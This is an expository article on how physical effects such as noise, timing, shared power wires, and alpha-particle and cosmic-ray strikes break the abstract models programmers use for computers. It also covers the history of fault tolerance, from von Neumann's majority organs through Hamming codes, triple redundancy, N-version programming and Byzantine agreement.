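# When hardware physics breaks software-level models of computers

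## The layers between physics and software

Programmers treat a computer as an abstract machine with a memory and a processor. Each numbered memory cell keeps its value until an instruction changes it, and the processor carries out instructions exactly as the manufacturer's manual defines them. The real computer is made of silicon and metal, through which charge moves. The abstract machine predicts its behaviour so well that most programmers never think about the silicon, but the predictions sometimes fail. A particle from space can turn a stored 0 into a 1. A program that reads one row of memory many thousands of times can corrupt data in a nearby row, an effect called Rowhammer. Speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before confirming that they are needed, can expose one program's secrets to another.

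Engineers have studied such failures since the 1970s. The failures matter to anyone whose reasoning about a program assumes that hardware runs it faithfully. That includes theorists of artificial agents, since an agent that runs on a computer is part of the physical world it has to model.

A stack of abstraction layers separates the physics from the program. Each layer is a level of description that hides the level beneath it. For example, gates hide voltages, and instructions hide gates. A leak occurs when the hidden level makes the higher level's predictions false or incomplete.

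### From fields to bits

The lowest layer consists of electric and magnetic fields, which Maxwell's equations describe at every point in space. Engineers don't design processors at this level. In the introductory MIT course *6.002 Circuits and Electronics*, Agarwal (2007) presents the first simplification as lumping matter. The engineer describes a piece of material by a single number, such as its resistance, and connects these "lumped" elements with ideal wires. The resulting circuit diagram does not represent distances. This simplification is valid only if no magnetic flux changes outside the elements, no charge builds up, and signals change slowly compared with the time light takes to cross the circuit.

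*Violating the abstraction barrier*, a later lecture by Agarwal in the same course, deliberately breaks the last condition. Agarwal attached about 500 feet of cable to a point in a circuit and applied a 5-volt step. The circuit diagram predicts an immediate jump to 5 V, but the voltage rose to 2.5 V and stayed there for a while before rising to 5 V. At first, the near end of the cable behaves like a resistor equal to the one in the source, so the point gets half the voltage. The wave then travels to the open far end and reflects, adding the other half when it returns. Light travels roughly a foot in a nanosecond, so the same effect appears on an inch-wide chip once its signals switch in a tenth of a nanosecond.

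The next simplification replaces exact voltages with two ranges. A wire can carry any voltage, and a little noise can make 3.8 V and 3.9 V indistinguishable. Designers therefore agree to recognise only a high range, which stands for 1, and a low range, which stands for 0, with a forbidden region in between. This works because devices follow what Agarwal calls the static discipline, a rule that valid inputs must produce valid outputs and that outputs must meet a stricter standard than inputs. The gap between the two standards is the noise margin. For a 1, it is the lowest voltage a sender may output (VOH) minus the lowest that a receiver must accept (VIH). For a 0, it is the highest voltage a receiver must accept (VIL) minus the highest that a sender may output (VOL).

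Real numbers help here. Texas Instruments' *SNx4HC04 Hex Inverters* (1982) is the datasheet for a cheap chip holding six inverters, gates that turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. With a 4.5 V supply, and over the commercial version's full temperature range, the guaranteed limits are these:

| | Light load (20 µA) | Heavier load (4 mA) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output for a 1 (VOH) | 4.40 V | 3.84 V |
| Lowest input accepted as a 1 (VIH) | 3.15 V | 3.15 V |
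| Noise margin for a 1 | 1.25 V | 0.69 V |
| Highest input accepted as a 0 (VIL) | 1.35 V | 1.35 V |
| Highest output for a 0 (VOL) | 0.10 V | 0.33 V |
| Noise margin for a 0 | 1.25 V | 1.02 V |

Suppose the first inverter in a chain of lightly loaded inverters outputs a 1 at 4.4 V, and interference on the wire removes 1 V. The second inverter receives 3.4 V, which still counts as a 1 because it is above 3.15 V. It outputs a 0 at no more than 0.1 V, and the third inverter turns this into a 1 at 4.4 V or more. Each gate removes errors that would add up in an analogue chain, so a signal can pass through thousands of gates without degrading.

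If the interference removes 1.5 V, the second inverter receives 2.9 V, which is inside the forbidden region, and Texas Instruments guarantees nothing about its output. If the interference removes 3.2 V, the inverter receives 1.2 V, which is a valid 0, and outputs a clean 1 where a 0 should be. No later voltage in the chain shows the error, because gates restore wrong bits to clean voltages just as they restore correct ones.

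An input in the forbidden region has no defined logic value, and it can also cause electrical problems. Such an inverter has one transistor that connects its output to the supply and another that connects it to ground. A valid input switches on only one of them, but an intermediate voltage switches on both, so current flows straight from the supply to ground. Texas Instruments' *Implications of Slow or Floating CMOS Inputs* explains that when the outputs switch, they disturb the chip's own ground voltage, which can push a slowly rising input back across the threshold and make the output oscillate. In one of its examples, a larger device with 36 pins drifting near the threshold dissipates about a watt and overheats. Manufacturers therefore also limit how long an input may take to change. For the inverter above, the limit is 500 nanoseconds at 4.5 V.

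### Gates, clocks and memory

Once voltages are treated as bits, a gate is a function from bits to bits, and a small table of inputs and outputs describes it completely. The table leaves out transistors, heat and time. The inverter in the example typically takes 9 nanoseconds to respond to a change in input, and up to 24 over the temperature range. Until it responds, its output doesn't match the table.

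Clocked circuits solve this with a regular signal, the clock, that marks when storage elements sample their inputs. The designer spaces the ticks widely enough for every gate to settle before the next one. Designers can then leave whatever happens between ticks out of the description and treat the circuit as a machine that moves from one state to the next in discrete steps. Agarwal points out that the same method works for the long cable, because a circuit that samples the voltage late enough never registers the pause at 2.5 V.

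Computers store state between steps in two main kinds of memory cell. Static random-access memory (SRAM) holds a bit in a loop of two inverters, each feeding the other, usually with two more transistors that give access to the loop. While the power is on, each inverter continually restores the other's signal. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) uses one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a tiny amount of charge. The bit's value depends on whether the capacitor is charged or empty. DRAM cells are much smaller and cheaper than SRAM cells, so computers use them for main memory.

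A DRAM cell stores its bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge slowly drains away, and the cell has no gate to restore it. To read any cell, the chip opens the whole row containing it, which connects each capacitor in the row to a sensing wire and largely empties it. Amplifiers at the edge of the array then detect whether each cell held a 0 or a 1 and write the full value back. The chip refreshes each row by repeating this operation on a schedule, typically once every 64 milliseconds, or every 32 in the newer DDR5 generation. Between refreshes, nothing corrects a cell whose charge has shifted, and if it shifts far enough, the next refresh writes the wrong value back at full strength.

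DRAM is also slow compared with a processor, so processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, small SRAM memories on the same chip. A read that the cache can serve takes a few clock cycles, while one that has to go to main memory may take hundreds (Reineke 2026, *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*).

### From the processor to the program

A processor's microarchitecture is its internal machinery. It includes caches, the pipeline, which works on several instructions at once, and predictors, which guess what the program will do next. The layer above it, the instruction set architecture, defines what programmers can rely on each instruction to do to registers and memory. Reineke models both layers as state machines. In the microarchitectural model, each step is one clock cycle, and the state includes the contents of caches and predictors. The architectural model advances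 one instruction at a time and its state contains only registers and memory, so it leaves out caches and cycle counts.

The operating system hides more of the hardware. It gives each program what looks like one large, flat memory, although some of the data may be on a disk, and it presents the disk as folders and files. Programming languages then hide registers and addresses. Ediger (2022) observes in *How Effective Abstractions Are Opinionated* that even the procedure and the loop have no counterpart in the way hardware executes code.

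### When an abstraction holds, and three ways it leaks

All these layers have a common form, which allows a general definition. Let R be a map from physical states to abstract states, such as the rule that reads 3.4 V as a 1. Let H stand for what physics does to the machine over some interval, and C for what the abstract model predicts over the same interval. The abstraction holds if, for every physical state p in the range of intended use,

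R(H(p)) = C(R(p)).

The answer is the same whether the machine steps first and the result is then mapped to the model, or the machine's starting state is mapped first and the model then steps. For the inverter with 3.4 V at its input, physics brings the output below 0.1 V, which maps to 0. Mapping first turns 3.4 V into 1, and the table then turns 1 into 0. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) draws the two routes as the sides of a square and requires only that they agree closely enough for the purpose at hand, since no measurement is exact. The theorist John Wentworth instead defines an abstraction as a summary of whatever information about a system remains relevant far away from it.

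If the physical and abstract routes disagree, a scientist corrects the model and an engineer corrects the machine, according to *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes computing as using the physical route to find the result the abstract one would have given. People run a computer because they do not already have the answer, so there may be nobody who can tell when the two routes disagree.

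Between the microarchitecture and the instruction set, the definition needs one adjustment because instructions take varying numbers of cycles. Reineke uses a version that compares the two machines only in cycles when an instruction finishes. In those cycles, registers and memory must match what the instruction set prescribes, and in all other cycles they must not change.

The simplest leaks produce wrong values, so the two routes give different answers, as when 3.2 V of interference made the inverter output a 1 instead of a 0. The same kind of failure occurs in memory when a bit flips, meaning that a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse, without any instruction to write it.

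A processor can leak information through timing even when every value it computes is correct. Reineke gives a toy processor in which a division takes 32 cycles, except when the divisor is 0 or 1, in which case it takes one. The processor satisfies the definition, but anyone who can time it precisely enough can learn something about the divisor. Caches can leak more. Suppose a program reads memory at a secret address and then at an address chosen by an attacker. If the cache starts out empty, the second read is fast only when both addresses fall in the same block of memory. With 32-byte blocks, the attacker can try one address after another and recover all but the last five bits of the secret address. Security researchers use the term side channel for any route by which timing, power use or some other effect outside the software-level model reveals information. Software can also create a timing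 leak without any help from the hardware. A program that waits either one second or a hundred, depending on a secret, reveals that secret on any machine.

The remaining kind involves inputs or outputs that the model does not contain. Agarwal connected two inverters to one power supply through a long, thick wire, with no signal path between them. When the first had to drive a 50-ohm resistor, dips and spikes appeared in the output of the second. Each time the first inverter switched, it changed the current through the shared wire, which produced a voltage along the wire proportional to its inductance and the current's rate of change. This made the second inverter's supply voltage fluctuate. A much stronger power supply made no difference, because the wire caused the fluctuations. The first inverter's switching was therefore an input to the second, but the circuit diagram shows the second with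 only its signal input.

The categories overlap. Running time is an output that the instruction set doesn't specify, and a voltage dip on a shared supply wire produces a wrong value once it exceeds the noise margin. The distinction still matters because a wrong value can make a correct program misbehave, while a timing leak exposes the program's data even though everything its author proved about its results still holds.

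### The law of leaky abstractions

Software engineers, working at the top of the stack, usually encountered the problem as slow programs. Gregor Kiczales, a researcher at Xerox PARC, argued in a 1992 paper that, contrary to textbooks, abstractions do not hide their implementations in practice; Embedded Artistry's *Towards a New Model of Abstraction in Software Engineering* reproduces much of the text. In a conference talk, Kiczales (1994) gave the example of a spreadsheet. A window system already provides boxes that a user can click on and type in, so a programmer should be able to build a spreadsheet from a hundred windows, one per cell. The result would probably be unusably slow, because implementers nearly always design window systems for a few elaborate windows. Kiczales called this kind of choice a mapping dilemma. Whatever the implementer decides, some users suffer, and the interface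 locks in the decision without really hiding it. He proposed a second interface through which users could adjust the implementation.

The programmer Joel Spolsky popularized this point in 2002 with *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, published on his blog, Joel on Software, which states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, the internet protocol that delivers data complete and in order. TCP runs on top of IP, which guarantees neither, so packets may be lost, damaged or arrive out of order. TCP checks what has arrived, has missing pieces sent again and puts everything back in sequence. It handles faults in packets much as a noise margin handles errors in voltage, and it too has limits. Resending cannot get data through a severed cable, and on an overloaded network the data arrive intact but late.

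Most of Kiczales's examples concern performance. Spolsky adds cases where the outcome itself changes, such as a mail system that treats files on a remote machine as local and fails to forward messages when that machine goes down.

Not everybody accepts the law of leaky abstractions. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* contains a strong counterexample, big-integer arithmetic. A big-integer library stores a number of any length as a series of machine words and multiplies it piece by piece. The map from machine words to integers is exact, so the product of two 500-digit numbers is the same whatever multiplication instruction the processor offers, provided that the processor and memory follow their specification and there is room for the result. But multiplication takes longer for longer numbers, and on some processors its time also depends on the values of the operands.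 This doesn't matter to somebody adding up invoices, but it may be a serious leak if the 500-digit number is a cryptographic key.

A second complaint is that the law cannot be false, because its defender can dismiss any abstraction that doesn't leak as trivial and count a microsecond's deviation as "some degree". Taken literally, the wording does allow this. The solution is to state in advance which observations the abstraction covers and how much error it permits. The chewed cable violates TCP's guarantee if that guarantee includes delivery, but not if it covers only the completeness and order of whatever arrives. Reineke describes leakage contracts that do this for timing by listing, for each instruction, which operands may influence what an attacker can measure. For the toy processor, it is enough to list the divisor, and a single timing difference that the divisor could not explain would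 refute the contract.

On these terms the law fails for some individual layers. Ediger cites CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source code specifies, and concludes that the abstraction of compilation does not leak there. Such a proof is possible because the source code and the compiled output are both mathematical objects. The lowest mapping in the stack connects a mathematical object to physical matter, so people can establish it only by measurement, within a tolerance and for the conditions they tested. The law is therefore most plausible as a claim about whole computers.

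Abstractions are still useful despite these problems. Jeff Atwood, who writes Coding Horror, timed a database query that took 827 milliseconds in its natural form and would take about 404 if split into 49 smaller queries with the same result. He called the query tool a failed abstraction but kept using it. Ediger takes a similar view of hardware, saying that processors and memory fail so rarely that programmers can ignore the possibility, at least on Earth. Where a fault would do serious harm, buyers install error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair a limited number of flips, and leave the software unchanged. Programmers can ignore hardware faults only as long as hardware designers keep failure rates low.

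## Building reliable computers from unreliable parts, from the 1950s

Hardware designers keep failure rates low partly by choosing better components and partly by adding spare ones, arranged so that a few failures do not change the result. To calculate whether such an arrangement will work, a designer needs a fault model, which is a statement of which failures may occur, how often, and how independently of one another. The fault model adds physical failure to the abstract description of the machine. For example, a gate that always follows its table of inputs and outputs becomes a gate that gives the wrong output once in a million operations, at random. The designer can then calculate how often the whole machine will fail, with an accuracy that depends on how closely the model matches the real failures.

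### Von Neumann's error threshold

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann treated error as a normal part of computing. It began as five lectures at the California Institute of Technology and appeared in print in 1956. In its fault model, every component has the same small probability ε of giving the wrong output at each operation.

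Without correction, errors accumulate. Suppose a component stores a bit by feeding its output back to its input, and each cycle has probability ε of flipping the bit. After s cycles, the probability that the bit is still right is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. With one error per thousand cycles on average, this falls to about 57% after a thousand cycles and then approaches 50%, the same as random guessing.

Von Neumann's remedy was the majority organ, a component with three inputs that outputs whatever value at least two of them carry. Suppose that all three inputs should agree, and that each is wrong independently with probability η. The probability that at least two are wrong is 3η²(1 − η) + η³, or 3η² − 2η³. Since the organ itself also errs with probability ε, its output is wrong with probability

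ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If a majority organ fails 1% of the time (ε) and each of its three inputs is wrong 5% of the time (η), its output is wrong 1.7% of the time. A second stage, fed by three such outputs, lowers the error rate to about 1.1%, and with further stages it settles near 1.03%. It cannot fall below 1%, because the last organ itself fails that often. If ε is 1/6 or more, repeated voting pushes the error rate toward one half, whatever it was at the start.

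The limit of 1/6 applies to the best case, in which all three inputs would be equal if there were no errors. In a real circuit the inputs usually carry different signals, so the designer has to add voting stages. Von Neumann found a way to do this for any circuit without feedback, but it requires ε below 0.73% and roughly triples the number of components for each extra step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 10⁷⁶ times as many components.

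A second construction, multiplexing, avoids this explosion. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires and carries out each operation N times in parallel. A bundle represents a 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on, and a 0 if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction, like a voltage in the forbidden region. After each operation, a restoring stage pushes the proportion back towards 0% or 100%, as a logic gate does with voltages. Multiplexing works for ε below about 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions in two or three out of ten billion.

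Components that fail at a modest rate can form a machine that almost never fails, but the redundancy this required was impractical in the 1950s. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000-fold multiplexing to run for eight hours between errors.

The construction also depends on shuffling the wires between stages. Otherwise, three wires that branched from a single output could meet again at the same majority organ, where one error would determine the majority. Von Neumann conceded that a constant failure rate ε was "an unrealistic assumption". Real failure rates vary between components and depend on each component's inputs, history and surroundings.

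### Correcting flipped bits

Protecting stored data from errors takes much less redundancy than protecting computation. The method, error-correcting codes, came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, where two relay computers with a total of 8,900 relays had two or three relay failures a day. Their circuits detected the failures, but during unattended nights and weekends a detected failure often stopped the calculation. Richard Hamming's *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950) showed how a machine could also locate a wrong bit and repair it.

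The smallest useful version protects four data bits with three check bits. The check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data bits occupy positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The writer sets each check bit so that a particular group of positions contains an even number of 1s:

- check A covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- check B covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- check C covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data 1100 (the number 12) becomes 0111100. If position 5 flips, the memory returns 0111000. Check A covers 0, 1, 0, 0 and fails because it contains an odd number of 1s. Check B covers 1, 1, 0, 0 and passes. Check C covers 1, 0, 0, 0 and fails. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, in the order C, B, A, gives 101, which is 5 in binary, so the hardware flips position 5 back. This works because each position is covered by exactly the checks that match the 1s in its binary number.

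The code cannot correct two flips. If positions 5 and 6 both change, the memory returns 0111010. Checks A and B fail and C passes, giving 011, or 3. The hardware then flips position 3, which was correct, and produces 0101010, the valid code for 2. Every check now passes, even though the data has changed from 12 to 2.

Hamming's solution was an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even. One flip makes the total odd. Two flips leave it even but still cause other checks to fail, so the hardware can flag an error that it cannot repair. Engineers call this single-error-correct, double-error-detect (SEC-DED) coding. Server memory commonly uses it with 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, and "ECC" (error-correcting code) in descriptions of memory usually means SEC-DED. Three flips can still produce a wrong correction. If positions 5, 6 and 7 all flip, the total is odd and the other checks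 indicate position 4. The hardware reports a successful correction and returns 11 instead of 12.

SEC-DED assumes that bit flips are rare and independent, so three in one word almost never happen. But a server typically spreads each word over many chips, with perhaps four bits on each, and a fault in one chip's shared circuitry can corrupt all four. Chipkill codes tolerate the loss of a whole chip. One approach assigns the chip's bits to different code words, so that each word contains only one error. Another treats the four bits as a single symbol and corrects whole symbols. On one large system, chipkill reduced node failures from uncorrected memory errors about fortyfold compared with SEC-DED, because much of the danger had come from bits failing together.

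Correcting errors only on reading is also not enough for data that nobody reads for weeks. DRAM refresh doesn't help, since it preserves wrong values too. Gács (1986), building on von Neumann's work, stated the general principle that stored information decays and machines must actively maintain it. In practice, hardware does this by scrubbing. It regularly reads through the whole memory, corrects single flips and writes the results back before a second flip can occur in the same word. If flips occur independently, scrubbing ten times as often cuts the number of uncorrectable pairs about tenfold. Scrubbing cannot prevent pairs that occur at the same moment, as when one particle upsets two cells.

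### Three copies and a vote

Error-correcting codes protect stored data, but a processor can also compute the wrong answer. The standard protection against this is triple modular redundancy, in which three identical units do the same work and a voter passes on the majority result. NASA design guidance described it as popular, and flight computers have long used voting.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derived the benefit. Let R be the probability that one unit works throughout a mission, and assume that the voter is perfect. The system works if all three units work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3R²(1 − R). The sum is

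3R² − 2R³.

If each unit has a 1% chance of failing, R is 0.99 and the formula gives 0.999702, so the system has about a 0.03% chance of failing.

Triplication lowers reliability when a single copy's reliability, R, is below 0.5. Under the usual assumption of a constant failure rate, a computer that must run for as long as its average time to failure has only a 37% chance of finishing, and triplicating the whole machine lowers this to 31%. Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated that splitting the computer into 60 modules and triplicating each one raises the chance to 95%, because the machine then fails only if two copies of the same module fail. With realistic voters, which can also fail, about 67 modules give the same result.

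All of these figures multiply probabilities together, and that step is valid only if the units fail independently. Suppose that each unit still has a 1% chance of failing, but that one failure in ten comes from a shared cause that strikes all three copies at once. The shared cause has a probability of 0.1%, and each unit has a further 0.9% chance of failing alone. The system fails with probability of roughly

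0.001 + 3(0.009)² ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

This is four times the previous figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding more copies hardly helps:

| Arrangement | Failure chance if all failures are independent | Failure chance if one in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1% | 1% |
| Three units with voting | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Five units with voting | 0.001% | 0.10% |

In the right-hand column, no number of copies can improve on a single unit by more than a factor of ten. Further improvement requires reducing the shared causes of failure, for example by giving each unit its own power supply and clock. Voltage dips on a shared supply wire, like those Agarwal produced, can reach every copy.

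Engineers call failures that affect many parts at once common-cause failures, and von Neumann had noticed a biological version. In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled von Neumann asking how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. Alcohol affects all the neurons at once, so a simple vote among them would not explain how he could still do these things.

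### Programs that failed together

Identical units also share their design mistakes, so three copies of a wrong program will all give the same wrong answer. In the 1970s engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the computer takes the majority answer. This helps only to the extent that people who work separately make different mistakes.

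Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two American universities wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

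Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, the expected number was about 127, so the excess was about 100 standard deviations. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

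About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had debugged. One explanation they considered was that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

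The experiment covered one small problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that the reliability of N-version programming could fall short of what the independence formula predicts, not that the technique was useless. A replication with AI coding agents supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents running models from several companies and obtained 48 programs that passed the initial tests. At least two of the programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, while the independence formula predicted 115. Many used the circle through three points where the problem called for the smallest circle containing them.

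Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. One program failed 10,469 times alone, but the other two programs in its group could outvote it. Voting could not remove a fault that two programs in a group shared, and the worst groups failed 419 times. Using different programming languages did not guarantee different mistakes. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

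These results concern design faults in software. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers more readily accept that failures are independent when they come from hardware wearing out. But processors are also designed, and identical processors contain the same design errors.

### When a faulty part sends conflicting signals

Voting also requires the working units to start from the same input. A broken sensor can prevent this by putting a voltage on a wire in the forbidden region between 0 and 1, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed such failures through a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. Engineers now call a fault Byzantine if the faulty part may behave in any way, including sending different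 values to different recipients.

Three units cannot tolerate even one Byzantine fault. Suppose unit A sends a value to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B receives a 1 from A, but C reports that it received a 0. If C is faulty, B must use the 1 that A sent. If A is faulty and sent different values, B receives the same messages, so it again uses 1. By the same argument, C must use the 0 that it received. When A is the faulty unit, B and C are therefore both working correctly but act on different values.

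Adding a fourth unit solves the problem. A sends its value to B, C and D. Each of them passes on what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of its three values. If A is faulty and sends three different values, B, C and D all hold the same three, and a fixed rule for ties gives them the same answer. If D is faulty instead, B and C each hold two correct copies, so the majority is correct whatever D sends.

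In general, tolerating f Byzantine faults takes at least 3f + 1 units, whereas simple voting on a common input takes 2f + 1. The units must also exchange many more messages. Lamport and colleagues saw only one way to reduce this overhead, which was to assume something about how parts fail, for instance that a broken computer goes silent but never gives a wrong answer. They also showed that if units can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, the working units can agree however many others are faulty.

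### Cheaper ways to check a computation

Many systems do not need to keep running through a fault, as long as they detect it. These systems commonly use lockstep processors, in which two identical processors execute the same instructions and a circuit compares their outputs in every clock cycle. If the outputs differ, the system stops, restarts or switches to a backup, because the comparison cannot show which processor is wrong. Designers often run one processor a few cycles behind the other, so that a brief disturbance on the power supply affects them at different points in the program. The delay does not help detect a design error, which produces the same wrong output in both processors.

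Some calculations allow a much cheaper check. Algorithm-based fault tolerance adds redundancy to the mathematics of the task, most often to matrix multiplication. Take this product:

| First matrix | Second matrix | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The column sums of the first matrix are 4 and 6. Multiplying this extra row by the second matrix gives 62 and 72, which must equal the column sums of the product. Multiplying the first matrix by the row sums of the second (11 and 15) gives 41 and 93, which must equal the row sums of the product. If a fault turns the 22 into 26, the sums of the first row and second column are each too large by 4. The error is therefore in the entry where they cross, and subtracting 4 corrects it. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the extra row and column add only about 0.2% to the multiplications. With rounded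 numbers, the sums may not match exactly even without a fault, so the check needs a tolerance and misses errors smaller than that.

### Failures outside the fault model

A designer can add a known common cause to a fault model, as in the calculation with one shared failure in ten, but cannot add one that nobody has thought of. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Testing cannot easily rule out such causes. If the independence formula gives a failure probability of 0.03% and a shared cause raises the true probability to 0.12%, an engineer would need thousands of trials to notice the difference.

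Deliberate failures are a more serious problem because they make the model's probabilities irrelevant. Suppose each bit in a word has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between memory scrubs, independently of the others. The chance that three particular bits all flip is then one in 10¹⁸, so a designer can reasonably ignore the possibility that SEC-DED will mistake those flips for a single-bit error and "correct" a stored 12 to 11. An attacker who can choose which bits flip will aim for such a pattern, as some Rowhammer attacks later did.

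In discussing signatures, Lamport and colleagues distinguished random malfunction from "malicious intelligence". Multiplying each message by a secret odd number is enough to guard against random malfunction, since a broken processor is unlikely to produce the right result by accident, but guarding against an attacker requires cryptography. Their protocols tolerate any behavior from a faulty unit, including whatever an attacker would choose, but they assume a limit on how many units are faulty. Four processors can tolerate one under an attacker's control. If all four have the same design, a method that corrupts one will probably corrupt the others as well.

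## Bit flips caused by alpha particles and cosmic rays, from 1978

In the late 1970s, bits began to flip at random in the Intel 2107, an early DRAM chip that held 4,096 bits. The affected cells worked normally once the computer wrote to them again, so these were soft errors, which corrupt a value without damaging the hardware. In 1978, Timothy May and Murray Woods of Intel found that alpha particles from traces of uranium and thorium in the chip's ceramic lid were flipping the bits. They published a fuller account in 1979.

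Their evidence included an analysis of the ceramic and tests that exposed chips to polonium-210, a strong source of alpha particles. *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, by the former IBM engineer Stewart Rauch, traces the contamination to a Colorado ceramics plant whose water contained waste from uranium mines upstream. Each square centimetre of lid emitted 200 to 700 alpha particles per thousand hours, and 1% to 3% of chips had an error in that time. A computer with a thousand such chips would have had 10 to 30 errors every six weeks. Even less radiation could disturb the next generation of chips, which held 16 kilobits. *Alpha-particle tracks in silicon and their effect on dynamic MOS RAM reliability* (Yaney, Nelson and Vanskike, 1979) puts the amount at less than one particle per square centimetre every ten hours.

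### From a particle track to a wrong bit

An alpha particle consists of two protons and two neutrons. It enters silicon with an energy of roughly 4 to 10 million electronvolts (MeV) and stops within 20 to 50 micrometres, knocking electrons loose along its path. Each MeV frees about 44 femtocoulombs (fC) of charge, so a 5.3 MeV particle from polonium-210 frees about 233 fC, or 1.5 million electrons. Beta particles and gamma rays spread their energy over millimetres or centimetres, which leaves too little charge near any one cell to flip its bit.

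Every transistor contains junctions whose strong electric fields pull the loose electrons away before most of them can recombine with the silicon atoms. The dense track also distorts the field, stretching it downwards into a funnel that draws in charge from deeper in the silicon. After the funnel collapses, a little more charge diffuses in. The circuit node at the junction receives all this charge as a brief pulse of current.

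The bit flips if the collected charge exceeds the critical charge, the smallest amount that changes the node's state. May and Woods introduced this concept, and engineers still use it. The critical charge falls as the node's capacitance or the supply voltage falls. A node with a critical charge of 50 fC would need to collect only about a fifth of the polonium particle's charge to flip. A DRAM cell cannot replace the lost charge before the next refresh. In an SRAM cell, the second inverter supplies current to restore the node, so the bit survives if the node recovers before the disturbance travels round the loop.

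A particle can also strike a logic gate, which stores nothing. The gate's output is wrong for a moment and then recovers, usually without affecting the computer. The next gate may block this brief pulse, as an AND gate does when its other input is 0, or a short pulse may fade as it passes through several gates. If the pulse reaches a storage element, it is stored only if it arrives when the clock makes that element sample its input. A pulse lasting 50 picoseconds in a circuit that samples every 500 picoseconds has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being sampled, and doubling the clock speed doubles the chance. *Soft Error Probability Estimation of Nano-scale Combinational Circuits* (2025) points out that two gates with the same design can also differ in sensitivity, because manufacturing variations and ageing shift the critical charge.

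### Cosmic rays at ground level

Engineers already knew that particles could disturb electronics in space. In 1975 a group at Hughes Aircraft attributed four upsets in 17 satellite-years of operation to cosmic rays. For computers on the ground, most engineers considered only electrical noise and alpha particles from the chip's own materials as causes of errors. In 1979 James Ziegler of IBM and William Lanford of Yale predicted in *Science* that cosmic rays would flip bits in those computers too.

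A cosmic ray hitting the atmosphere sets off a cascade of other particles, and the neutrons among them cause most of the resulting bit flips at ground level. A neutron has no electric charge, so it leaves no track and passes easily through walls. Occasionally, one shatters a silicon nucleus. In one such reaction, the nucleus loses two protons and two neutrons and becomes an unstable magnesium nucleus, which breaks up into a carbon nucleus, three alpha particles and a neutron. The charged fragments leave tracks in the silicon, as an alpha particle from the packaging does.

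*Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories* (O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues, 1996) describes how IBM tested the prediction by moving memory chips up mountains and into mines. In Leadville, Colorado, 3.1 km above sea level, cosmic rays caused more than ten times as many errors in one type of DRAM as near sea level. These chips also contained polonium-210, probably from a batch of nitric acid that a supplier's faulty equipment had contaminated. The polonium's activity halves every 138 days, so the error rate at a single site fell over time. The engineers used a measurement under 200 metres of rock to separate the errors caused by polonium from those caused by cosmic rays.

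IBM later ran 864 DRAM chips of 4 megabits each in East Fishkill, New York, for 4,671 hours and recorded 24 errors. It then ran the same chips under about 20 metres of rock for 5,863 hours and recorded none, although the earlier rate would have produced about 30. Cosmic rays had therefore caused nearly all the errors above ground. Lage, Burnett and colleagues (1993) at Motorola had reached the same conclusion about dense SRAM chips, contrary to the common view that alpha particles were mainly responsible.

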